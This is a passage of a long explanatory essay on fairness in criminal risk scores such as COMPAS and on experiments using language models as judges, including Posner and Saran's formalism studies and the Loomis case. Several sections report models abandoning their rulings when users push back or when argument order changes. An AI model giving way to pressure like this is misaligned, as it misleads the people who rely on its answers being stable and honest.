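| Equal shares | 23 | 3 | 421 | 66% |
| Standard | 431 | 141 | 151 | 77% |
| Equalised odds | 219 | 39 | 261 | 76% |

The equal-shares model labels only 23 people high risk, so it treats the races alike mainly by labelling almost everybody low risk. A court could do that with any tool by raising the threshold. Labelling nobody high risk would have been correct for 65% of these people, almost as many as the model gets right. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detainees constant, so their estimate of the harm from equal shares can't be compared directly with this result.

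The equalised-odds model supports Cofone and Khern-am-nuai better, because its overall accuracy is barely lower than the standard model's. But it makes 102 fewer false positives and 110 more false negatives, and whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. It also does not equalise the error rates in this test. The false positive rate is 7.5% for black defendants and 2.7% for others, and the false negative rates are 51% and 72% respectively.

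The argument depends on arrests being distorted in the right direction and by about the right amount. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests, which is strong evidence of such distortion in drug arrests. The evidence on violent crime is less favourable to their argument. Fogliato and colleagues found that a smaller share of violent incidents led to arrest when the offender was black, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues had used violent crime as their outcome. A fairness condition that lowered black defendants' scores for violence could therefore make those scores less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a correction could be too large or too small, but they have no measurement of the distortion to base its size on. Requiring equal shares would be exactly right only if the groups offended at the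 same rate.

Their claim that race causes higher scores is also open to doubt. They write that their comparisons control for criminal history, but their list of variables has no count of past arrests or convictions. It includes age, sex, marital status and whether the person was in jail. Differences in criminal record could therefore explain some of the 12% to 19% gap.

Two other points in their article are more persuasive. Developers can almost always build several models that are equally accurate but affect groups differently, so they can look for the one with the smallest disparity before sacrificing any accuracy. They can also choose inputs to account for distortions in the data. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, whose work the article cites, show that when police patrol some areas more heavily than others, leaving neighbourhood out of a model can improve its predictions of crime while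 worsening its predictions of arrest. Leaving it out corrects a known source of error, whereas a condition on group rates adjusts the results without identifying the source.

### Do the metrics miss the point?

Some people would still object to risk assessments if reoffending were measured perfectly. In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green (2020) distinguishes distorted records from real differences in reoffending, much as Mayson does. Green calls the real differences "population inequity" because they result from historical oppression, and better records cannot remove them.

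Green argues that calibration is the statistical equivalent of colour-blindness, because it treats people with the same risk alike and ignores why one group has more risk. Green reads the impossibility theorems as proof that such formal equality cannot produce substantive equality, or equality in people's actual conditions. Risk scores also focus attention on risky individuals, and so on jailing them, when better housing, healthcare and employment would reduce risk across the population. They may even hide the benefits of reforms. For example, some courts now text defendants reminders of their hearings, but tools trained on older data still overestimate how many will fail to appear.

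The theorems cannot support such a broad conclusion because they concern particular statistics, and equal error rates are not the same as equal conditions. In Long's cash programme, equalising false positive rates would have given less money to black defendants. Green and Hu had warned in an earlier paper against treating a conflict between statistics as proof that fairness in general is impossible, and that warning applies here too. The moral point does not depend on the theorems, since a society that created unequal risks may owe people more than an accurate measurement of those risks. It is less clear what this requires of a judge who must decide today whether to release one defendant, since the judge cannot order better housing for a neighbourhood.

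In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that researchers apply the concept of fairness to the wrong kind of thing when they ask whether an algorithm is fair, because what happens to people depends on the whole institution that uses it. Narayanan suggests that using COMPAS might have been unjust even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, since courts would still have jailed people for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that were hard to understand or challenge. Virginia's experience fits this view, because the judges' responses considerably changed the effects of the scores.

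Narayanan's clearest example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but there is little evidence that the products can identify good employees. The software distracts from companies' ignorance of how to choose staff, and the audit distracts from the software's failings. Narayanan calls fairness in such cases "a bandage for a bandage". People might gain more from a right to an explanation and an appeal.

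Narayanan thinks the statistics have some value. Unequal error rates can alert people to a discriminatory system, but no metric should become a target that designers must hit. Public pressure about disparities has also led to some improvements. For example, British police changed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool used in Durham because of concern that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. Critics often claim that small fixes delay deeper reform, and Narayanan admits that this is hard to test. A court that accepts the whole critique must still decide which disparities to investigate, and the arguments about calibration and error rates are relevant to that decision.

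### Which definition do people prefer?

Surveys have not found agreement among the public. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause asked people to choose between algorithms whose mistakes affected groups differently, in scenarios about criminal risk and skin cancer. Equal shares, the simplest definition, matched their choices best. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked 502 people to compare models for bail decisions. In each comparison, one property was equal across races and another differed. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but a substantial minority strongly preferred each option.

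Neither survey focused on infra-marginality. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judgments change when people learn that outcomes are harder to predict for one group. Participants read about a system that detects cancer in patients of two unnamed races. In a typical question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three combined systems on a scale from 1 to 7. The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

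When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a combined system that was also equally accurate for both races. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the difference. They rated it significantly higher than the system that averaged the two accuracies, but its lead over the system that gave both races the higher accuracy was mostly not statistically significant.

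Participants did not clearly favour preserving the gap if the race with better predictions also had more training data. They were more willing to preserve it if the race with worse predictions had more data, because a shortage of data could not then explain the gap. They seem to have accepted differences caused by the difficulty of the task more readily than differences that better data collection could remove.

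This is weak evidence about what the public would want from courts. Only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey met the conditions for inclusion, and Tong and colleagues had recruited mainly from technical circles. Unlike a more accurate cancer test, which helps the patient, a more accurate risk score may help the public by sending the defendant to jail. Participants also compared accuracy, not false positive rates or the shares of people detained. Still, their answers suggest that simpler surveys may disagree because people fill in different explanations for a disparity when the question does not provide one.

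### What could better data settle?

Some of these disputes are largely about facts. Better evidence on unreported crime would show whether arrests overstate or understate a group's offending, and by how much for each type of crime. This would narrow the dispute over what courts give up for fairness, because both sides want to predict harm but disagree about how well arrests measure it. Developers can test whether a tool has less useful information about one group. Researchers can also study whether detention does more damage to black defendants than to white defendants, although research cannot settle whose losses count.

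If a court has already decided to use risk scores, the arguments support requiring that the scores be calibrated by both race and sex, since judges would otherwise apply different thresholds to different groups without realising it. A single threshold for all groups is a sensible default, and a court that departs from it should be able to name the extra harm or measurement error that justifies the departure. Large gaps in error rates between groups call for an investigation, but they do not by themselves show whether the cause is a poor tool, distorted records or a difference in how risk is distributed within the groups.

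Suppose the records were perfect and the scores were calibrated for every relevant group, but one group still reoffended more because more of its members had grown up poor. Hedden and Long would find nothing unfair in the scores themselves. Green would object that the court was adding punishment to an existing injustice. Narayanan would still ask why the state may jail people for what they might do. A defendant who would not reoffend would still be more likely to go to jail if they came from the poorer group. Whether that defendant has grounds for complaint depends on whether a court must treat alike people who present the same risk or people who turn out to behave the same way, and more data could not settle that question.

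## What values does a language model bring to judging?

Unlike a risk score, a language model can draft the whole ruling, including the parts that turn on contested values.

The Third Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to house soldiers in private homes. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus whether the amendment would stop the governor of Colorado from staying in someone's house uninvited. Both answers were coherent and persuasive, but they contradicted each other because one model applied the word "soldier" literally and the other did not. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a law's wording or its purpose should prevail. A judge who saw only one answer might not notice that it depended on a position in that dispute.

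### Where do a model's norms come from?

Several things shape the values in a model's ruling, and different people control them:

| Source | Who controls it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer selects it, but millions of people wrote it | How the model writes and argues about law |
| Human feedback | The developer, who hires people to rate answers | Tone, caution and refusals |
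| Written principles used in training | The developer | General rules of conduct |
| Retrieved documents | The company that runs the search tool, or a user who uploads files | Which cases and commentary the answer draws on |
| Prompt | The vendor, who may write standing instructions, and the judge or clerk who asks the question | The model's role, its method and the framing of the issue |

A court that buys a finished product may control little more than its own question.

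The text that language models are trained on gives a slanted picture of judging. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) call this the "official story", in which the law consists of clear rules and judges have little discretion in applying them. Judges tell this story in their opinions, and textbooks repeat it. If a judge rules for someone partly out of pity, the opinion will cite a statute, and a model trained on the opinion has only the citation to learn from.

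Feedback and written principles add the developer's own standards to a model. When Posner and Saran asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide a case unethically, it produced several moral objections before eventually writing an opinion as an "unethical judge", with disclaimers before and after.

Retrieved documents can have an effect that nobody intended. Legal products such as Lexis+ AI and Westlaw CoCounsel search their own databases and add the results to the user's question. Coan and Surden warn that individual words in the added material can shift the answer. Even a sentence saying that originalism is only one way to read the Constitution might make an answer more originalist, because it contains the word. (Originalists hold that the Constitution means what its words meant to the public at the time of adoption.)

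### How much does the prompt decide?

To see how far instructions matter, Coan and Surden had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus act as Supreme Court justices. The models answered two questions that the real Court had recently decided, on abortion and on affirmative action in university admissions. Each question came with four different instructions about method. Both models gave these answers on abortion:

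| Instruction | Are all bans on elective abortion before viability unconstitutional? |
|---|---|
| No method specified | Yes |
| Follow the liberal approach of Justices Brennan and Marshall | Yes |
| Follow originalism | No |
| Follow originalism, with a paragraph on what to do when the original meaning is unclear | Yes |

The last two instructions name the same theory. The added paragraph said that original meaning is often uncertain and that judges may then consider precedent and moral reasoning, which many originalists accept. A judge could include or omit the paragraph without thinking that doing so was choosing the result.

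The researchers then gave the models standard counterarguments that a first-year law student could produce and asked them to reconsider. Both models reversed their answers to all eight prompts. This was a small demonstration on 2024 models, without the parties' briefs or many repeated runs. Newer models vary widely in how easily they change their answers when challenged.

Coan and Surden argue that when a court removes a value judgment from one stage of a decision, the judgment reappears at another, such as the wording of the prompt. They call this the law of conservation of judgment. One reply is that moving a judgment can still be an improvement. A court that used one fixed prompt for every case would have to choose its method once, in writing, instead of leaving each judge to choose a method case by case. But the court would still need a reason to prefer that method, and the model's training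 would still fill in whatever the prompt left open.

### The war crimes appeal

Experiments on human judges offer a way to compare a model's norms with theirs. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal closely modelled on a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and later repeated the experiment with 91 students. Posner and Saran then gave the same case to GPT-4o.

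The defendant was a military commander who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the army's crimes. The main legal issue on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant, which gave four versions of the case. Some participants received a precedent saying that such proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and others received one requiring it, which supported reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

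The researchers treated precedent as legally relevant and the defendant's later attitude as irrelevant. On that view, a formalist judge, who decides by the stated rule or precedent, should respond only to the precedent. Legal realists argue that real judges also respond to morality, policy and sympathy.

Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times. The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o to process, so they had the model summarise it and the precedent first. These are the shares of each group that upheld the conviction, worked out from the published comparisons:

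| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld 56% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 93% of the unsympathetic defendant's. GPT-4o upheld 90% and 84%, not a statistically significant difference. The precedent did affect GPT-4o, which upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when it did not. In this respect the model resembled the students. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), an earlier version of the study, called GPT-4o "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

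The label fits GPT-4o only in comparison with the judges. When the precedent supported reversal, the model still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs, so it followed the precedent in only 61 of 100 runs overall. That was not necessarily a legal error, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards upholding decisions, since appeal courts uphold most of the decisions they review. The model was also unstable, with 24 of the 100 outcomes changing when they later repeated the experiment with the same settings.

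The judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favored overturning it, which neither formalism nor sympathy explains. With only 31 judges spread over four versions, the result may be due to chance.

GPT-4o, the judges and the students each explained their decisions in a short paragraph. Precedent appeared in 99% of GPT-4o's explanations, 61% of the judges' and 63% of the students'. None of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned policy, meaning the effect of the ruling on future conduct, while 63% of the students' did. No explanation mentioned sympathy, even those from the judges whose decisions seemed to depend on it.

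### Attempts to make the model judge like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried to bring GPT-4o closer to the human judges by changing its instructions.

The researchers first asked the model to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, so its forecasts missed almost all the variation among real judges.

Next, they told the model that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. In its explanations, the model acknowledged the defendant's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant, and it upheld convictions more often than before. Precedent also no longer affected its decisions. Two other versions of the instruction, one referring to regret instead of sympathy, did no better.

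The researchers also gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's 1949 story *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies consider whether trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion are guilty of murder. The model predicted that two of the five judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when the researchers told it to adopt each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. As a "legal realist", it used policy arguments to defend the existing rule.

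Asking the model to imagine that it was a participant in a social science experiment made no difference, but asking it to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court was right produced a significant sympathy effect. Posner and Saran say that this made GPT-4o more like a human judge, but in the effect they describe, the model agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, whereas the judges had been more lenient to him.

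Newer models were mostly further from the judges. The researchers repeated the original test in 14 more configurations, using GPT-4o at other settings and six newer models. Twelve of the 14 were closer to the students than to the judges, but Gemini 3 Pro was still far from both groups. On average, its rates differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points and from the students' by 33. A model that followed the precedent every time would differ by 58 and 35 points, so Gemini 3 Pro was apparently a much stricter formalist than the students.

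A few configurations did respond to sympathy, and the effect was again reversed in one of them, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Posner and Saran suggest that these models could pick up subtle cues because they received the full documents, while GPT-4o worked from summaries. That explanation is doubtful because the cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o also received in full.

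### A car accident and a cap on damages

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary case than a war crimes appeal. It came from an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had conducted with 61 federal judges. A woman was severely injured as a passenger in her friend's car, and a court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

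Which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a firm rule of applying the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" with the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

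GPT-5 chose the outcome that the designers considered correct in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time. Their results, again worked out from the published differences, form a pattern:

| Where the court sat | Outcome treated as correct | Judges who chose it: sympathetic plaintiff | Judges who chose it: sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | No cap | 100% | 75% |
| Wyoming (rule) | Cap | 33% | 100% |
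| South Dakota (standard) | No cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Cap | 18% | 33% |

Each figure comes from only a few judges, and sympathy had no statistically significant effect overall. But the judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law, as the designers read it, required it in 46%, and they avoided it more under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's rule.

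Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly below the judges. GPT-4.1 always followed South Dakota's standard and never Wyoming's rule, apparently because it applied the law of the shared home state regardless of the court's own law. Some of the models, including GPT-4o, avoided the cap much as the judges did, but the two strongest models tested did not.

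### Are the judges' departures errors or equity?

On the formalist reading, the judges got the law wrong. An injured passenger in Wyoming should not receive $250,000 from one judge and $750,000 from another on identical facts. Posner and Saran note that judges sometimes made plain mistakes, such as misidentifying the state where the plaintiff lived. In the war crimes experiment, about a tenth of the judges announced a decision that contradicted their written reasoning, which GPT-4o never did. The judges had only about an hour for each case, so they would probably make fewer such mistakes in real cases.

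On the realist reading, judges depart from a rule when following it would be unjust, and a legal system needs people who will do that because legislators cannot foresee every case. A cap that looks reasonable in a statute can leave a badly injured woman with a third of what a court thinks she lost. Many judges outside the experiment have reached a similar view, and fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on this kind of damages. In 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment, the Kansas court struck down the cap it had used.

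Posner and Saran also doubt that all the judges' apparent departures from the law were real. Under South Dakota's standard, courts consider where the injury and the conduct took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. A shared home state is only "likely" to matter most. One judge who chose Kansas law pointed out that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas. If that was a legitimate use of discretion, the gap between GPT-5 and the judges is smaller than 48 percentage points. GPT-5's perfect score then also looks less impressive, because the model read a flexible standard the same way every time.

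Posner's main argument against treating the models as better judges is that they resemble law students. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument is weaker than it sounds, because students may lack a judge's experience in most respects and still be right to ignore whether a defendant is likeable. The resemblance has also faded, since the strongest models follow the law far more consistently than the students did.

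The damages cap experiment is a better example of equity than the war crimes experiment. Equity means making an exception for a reason that a judge could defend to the losing party, such as the injustice of undercompensating someone for a serious injury. It would be much harder to justify to a war criminal's victims that he should go free because he later joined a reconciliation commission, and none of the judges tried to. Even in the damages experiment, the judges generally avoided the cap without saying so, whereas the Kansas Supreme Court gave its reasons and changed the law for everyone.

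A formalist model could work well alongside judges who make exceptions openly, but it would be a bad replacement for them because the law often changes after judges disagree. Posner and Saran suggest that human judges' varied philosophies are a strength that a single model may be unable to reproduce. If every court in South Dakota used GPT-5 for cases like this one, no trial court would write the dissenting view for an appeal court to consider.

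### Does the better advocate win?

Both experiments had an outcome that the designers could call correct. Many disputes have no such outcome, so a judge has to weigh two plausible arguments. A good judge should be open to persuasion but should not simply side with the more skilful lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested where models fall between being impossible to persuade and being too easily persuaded.

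One study used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models of different ability acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, which varied in model size and amount of reasoning, then picked a winner. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win half the time if the judge ignored the quality of the arguments.

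Every judge set-up favoured some advocates. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

These numbers alone do not show that the judges were too easily swayed. Better lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too, and the study had no human judges for comparison. Better arguments may also be stronger on the law. To check this, Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against itself and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won slightly more often in all eight match-ups, so legal content seems to have had some effect on the outcomes.

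In a second test, the researchers took cases that the models had already decided and swapped the order of the two sides. The winner changed in 11% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 18% for other large commercial models, and 58% for the smallest version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. These results are harder to excuse than those of the first test, because a ruling should not depend on whose brief came first. A court could reduce the problem by running every case in both orders and sending it to a human judge whenever the results differ.

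A judge can have a low persuadability score without being independent. The small GPT-5 model was the judge least affected by the quality of the advocates, but it changed its answer about 80% of the time when it received an argument for one side only. Suttle and Lillis conclude that it probably could not tell strong arguments from weak ones, and so chose partly at random.

The one-sided test also updates Coan and Surden's finding that models abandon their answers under pressure. GPT-5.1 switched in 6% to 11% of cases when it had stated a view and then received an argument against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 55% to 66%, far more often than when it received the same argument without its own earlier answer. Language models therefore do not inevitably give way to users, and a court would need to test the particular model it planned to use.

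### Is a model's answer evidence of what words mean?

Some judges have asked models the narrower question of what a word means. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an American appeal, concerned whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful and consulted chatbots. In a separate opinion, he suggested that judges looking for the ordinary meaning of legal texts should consider using language models as one tool among several. He argued that because models learn from everyday writing, their answers are evidence of how ordinary people use words.

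Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tested this idea on a classic puzzle, a sign that says "no vehicles in the park". In an earlier survey, about 2,800 English speakers had said whether objects such as bicycles and ambulances were vehicles. Engel and McAdams asked ChatGPT to estimate how many participants had called each object a vehicle, and tried different prompts until the estimates matched the survey reasonably well.

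Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the whole approach, even if models could imitate public opinion accurately. They make three arguments.

Pruss and Allen deny that a model would make interpretation objective, because meaning depends on context and someone has to choose the context. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Supreme Court justices who all claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of a 1964 law disagreed about whether firing someone for being gay was discrimination "because of" sex. They differed partly on whether attitudes to homosexuality in 1964 were relevant. A model cannot settle that question, because the person who writes the prompt must either include those attitudes or leave them out. Pruss and Allen accept that judges would become more consistent if they all used the same model and prompt, but engineers and whoever wrote the prompt would then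 make the choices.

They also argue that ordinary meaning is not a measurable fact. Judges who rely on it ask what a *reasonable* reader would understand, and deciding what is reasonable requires a value judgment. Engel and McAdams could check their prompts only because they already had the survey results, which a judge in a new case does not have.

Finally, they argue that deciding a case by a survey of 100 people, or a model's imitation of one, would be undemocratic. It would replace a judge's decision about what the law requires with the combined private opinions, including prejudices, of people nobody elected or appointed to decide the case.

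The third argument is strongest when the model answers the whole legal question and weaker when it supplies one piece of evidence. Ordinary readers' understanding can matter for fairness, because someone who buys an insurance policy or reads a sign at a park gate cannot be expected to know how lawyers use the words. How such people read them is partly a factual question that a survey would help to answer. But this is a reason to ask real people when the stakes justify the cost. A model's answer is a cheaper substitute, and the judge usually cannot check its accuracy.

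The way judges consult models makes checking harder. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point out in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that an ordinary chat window shows one answer and hides how much the answers would vary if the judge asked again. Newsom dealt with this better in a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, by repeatedly asking three models whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" that person. The models consistently answered that the phrase requires some tangible force. Such agreement makes a fluke unlikely, but the models might share a bias, since developers train them on similar text.

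### Does the model treat groups alike?

Researchers could test models for discrimination the way they test employers, by changing only a person's name, race or sex. The judging experiments come close to this.

In the war crimes appeal, the sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so ethnicity and remorse varied together. GPT-4o treated the two men about equally, which is mildly reassuring, but a bias against one nationality could have cancelled out a response to remorse. When the model acted as a legal scholar, it was harsher on the remorseful Croat, and either his ethnicity or his remorse could have been the reason. The car accident case varied the parties' jobs and wealth, with a paramedic in some versions and a drug dealer in others, and GPT-5 reached the same legal result in every version. But GPT-5 treated that case as having one right answer, and prejudice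 can more easily affect a decision when a judge is choosing a sentence or deciding whom to believe.

Pruss and Allen cite research in which models' answers to political questions leaned left and represented people over 65 poorly, and in which models described racial minorities as more alike than white people. Those studies examined opinions and descriptions rather than rulings. A more direct test of bias in rulings would give a model sentencing files that differ only in the defendant's name and compare the number of months it proposed. The test should use cases in which the law permits a wide range of sentences, because a model that follows clear rules perfectly could still be biased where the law leaves room for discretion.

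### Can a prediction be a judgment?

A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. One objection to AI judges is that even a perfect prediction of a ruling would not be a ruling. James Grimmelmann and colleagues argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that any human or computer can put words on a page, but that legal interpretation takes "something more". A court decision gets part of its authority from social practices, such as the appointment of a particular person who must answer for the result.

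A judge could supply the missing authority by reading the model's draft, agreeing with it and signing it, as judges already do with their clerks' drafts, but only if the judge really reviews it. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decide the outcome first and then ask a language model to write the reasons. A person does make the decision there. But writing out the reasons is also how a judge discovers that a decision cannot be justified, and a model that always argues for the judge's first view removes that check.

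Part of the objection does not apply to private arbitration, because the parties can agree in advance to accept a machine's decision. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform, and such systems could make decisions much faster and cheaper. Posner thinks AI may come into use in arbitration before it does in the courts. Developers must choose which disputes a system accepts, which past decisions it learns from, what standing instructions it receives about fairness and precedent, and whether a human arbitrator can change the result. Consent is a weaker justification when one party wrote the contract and the other, such as a customer or an employee, could not negotiate it.

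Posner and Saran propose a similar division of labour for public courts, in which AI could resolve low-stakes disputes whose rules are mechanical and widely accepted, and human judges would review its decisions. For close calls, Posner would rather have a person decide, even arbitrarily: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." GPT-5's results support using models where a rule is clear, and the effect of argument order is a good reason not to use them for close calls. However, someone has to decide which disputes are mechanical. Applying the Kansas damages cap would have looked mechanical in 2018, a year before the state's supreme court held that the cap violated the right to a jury trial.

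## Why does the public rarely see these choices, and what would show them?

A legislature has to pass a public law to lengthen sentences for young burglars, but a developer can produce a similar result by adding points for youth to a risk score, and nobody outside the company may find out. Even when the facts are public, the way courts buy, describe and test these systems can make a contested choice hard to recognise.

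### Trade secrecy and the case of Eric Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included three COMPAS risk scores, all high. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should be locked up. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

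Loomis appealed, arguing that the court's use of the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair legal procedure. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so he could not check whether his scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described a group rather than him, and that they were based partly on his sex. His expert witness pointed out that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

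Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), writing for the court, reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the resulting scores were wrong. He had also seen the same report as the judge, whereas judges in the precedents he cited had relied on information that defendants never saw.

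This reasoning lets a defendant correct false inputs but does not protect him from a bad formula. Loomis could have shown that he had 11 earlier arrests instead of 12, but he could not find out how much the twelfth had added to his score. The judge did not know either, which made the hearing more even but did not make the score easier to challenge.

The court barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Yet Bradley also lets judges use COMPAS to divert low-risk people from prison. It is hard to see how a judge could do that without using the score to help decide who goes to prison.

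Every sentencing report with COMPAS scores must now warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs facts and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
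- the corrections department was meant to use COMPAS for treatment, supervision and parole, and nobody developed it for sentencing.

Bradley expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but cited no evidence that they would. A judge who reads that some studies have raised questions about race still does not know whether the defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

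The justices had the same difficulty. In an opinion published with Bradley's, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers. They had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy. Abrahamson would have required trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would be hard for a judge who knows no more about the tool than the supreme court did.

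A company has a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying a product it spent years developing. But a simple linear formula can match COMPAS's accuracy, so a court that insists on a public formula probably gives up little accuracy. Courts can also order limited access, as the New York judge in *Flores v. Stanford* did by letting an expert inspect the data behind COMPAS.

### Buying a tool in place of passing a law

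Wisconsin's Department of Corrections selected COMPAS in 2012 for its own officers, who supervise and treat offenders. The scores then reached judges as attachments to sentencing reports, which made the department's choice of software part of how courts sentence people.

The evidence at the time was mixed. Bradley cites a 2007 report for California's prison department that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 follow-up found that the tool was reliable and that its general reoffending score met the usual standard for accuracy, though its violence score did not. Four years after choosing COMPAS, Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own population.

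Passing a law does not necessarily make the design choices public. Kentucky's legislature requires judges to consider the results of a risk assessment at sentencing. Ohio's legislature told the state corrections department to select "a single validated risk assessment tool" for uses that include sentencing. Legislators in both states voted on whether courts should have a tool, but in Ohio the tool's developers decided what would count as reoffending.

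The same pattern is appearing with language models. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) reviews the use of AI in UK justice for the Nuffield Foundation. Of the 13 tools whose developers disclose the type of model, 11 run on general-purpose commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT family. Suppliers often update these models with little notice and withdraw old versions. A new version may be better at some tasks and worse at others, or may start refusing to discuss certain legal topics. A court that tests a system in January could be using a different one by June without having decided to change it.

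A court has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. Sargeant's accompanying policy brief recommends that buyers insist on clear costs, the ability to audit the system and the freedom to change provider, because depending on a commercial system is the hardest choice to reverse. Buyers could also ask each bidder about the contested choices, including what its tool predicts, which facts it uses and which errors it is mainly designed to avoid.

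### What "high risk" leaves out

A judge who reads that a defendant is "high risk" does not learn how likely the outcome is, what period the forecast covers or where the threshold lies. A judge who sees a tall bar marked "violent" could also easily assume that the defendant has a violent past, which may be wrong. Bradley quotes guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department explaining that a person who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has done badly under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

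A label can stay vague even when it is written into law. In 2018, California's legislature passed a bill to replace cash bail with a system based on risk assessment. The text, published by the California Attorney General, defined "high risk" as having "a significant level of risk". Officials could have set the threshold at 10% or 40% and met that definition. Voters rejected the bill in a 2020 referendum.

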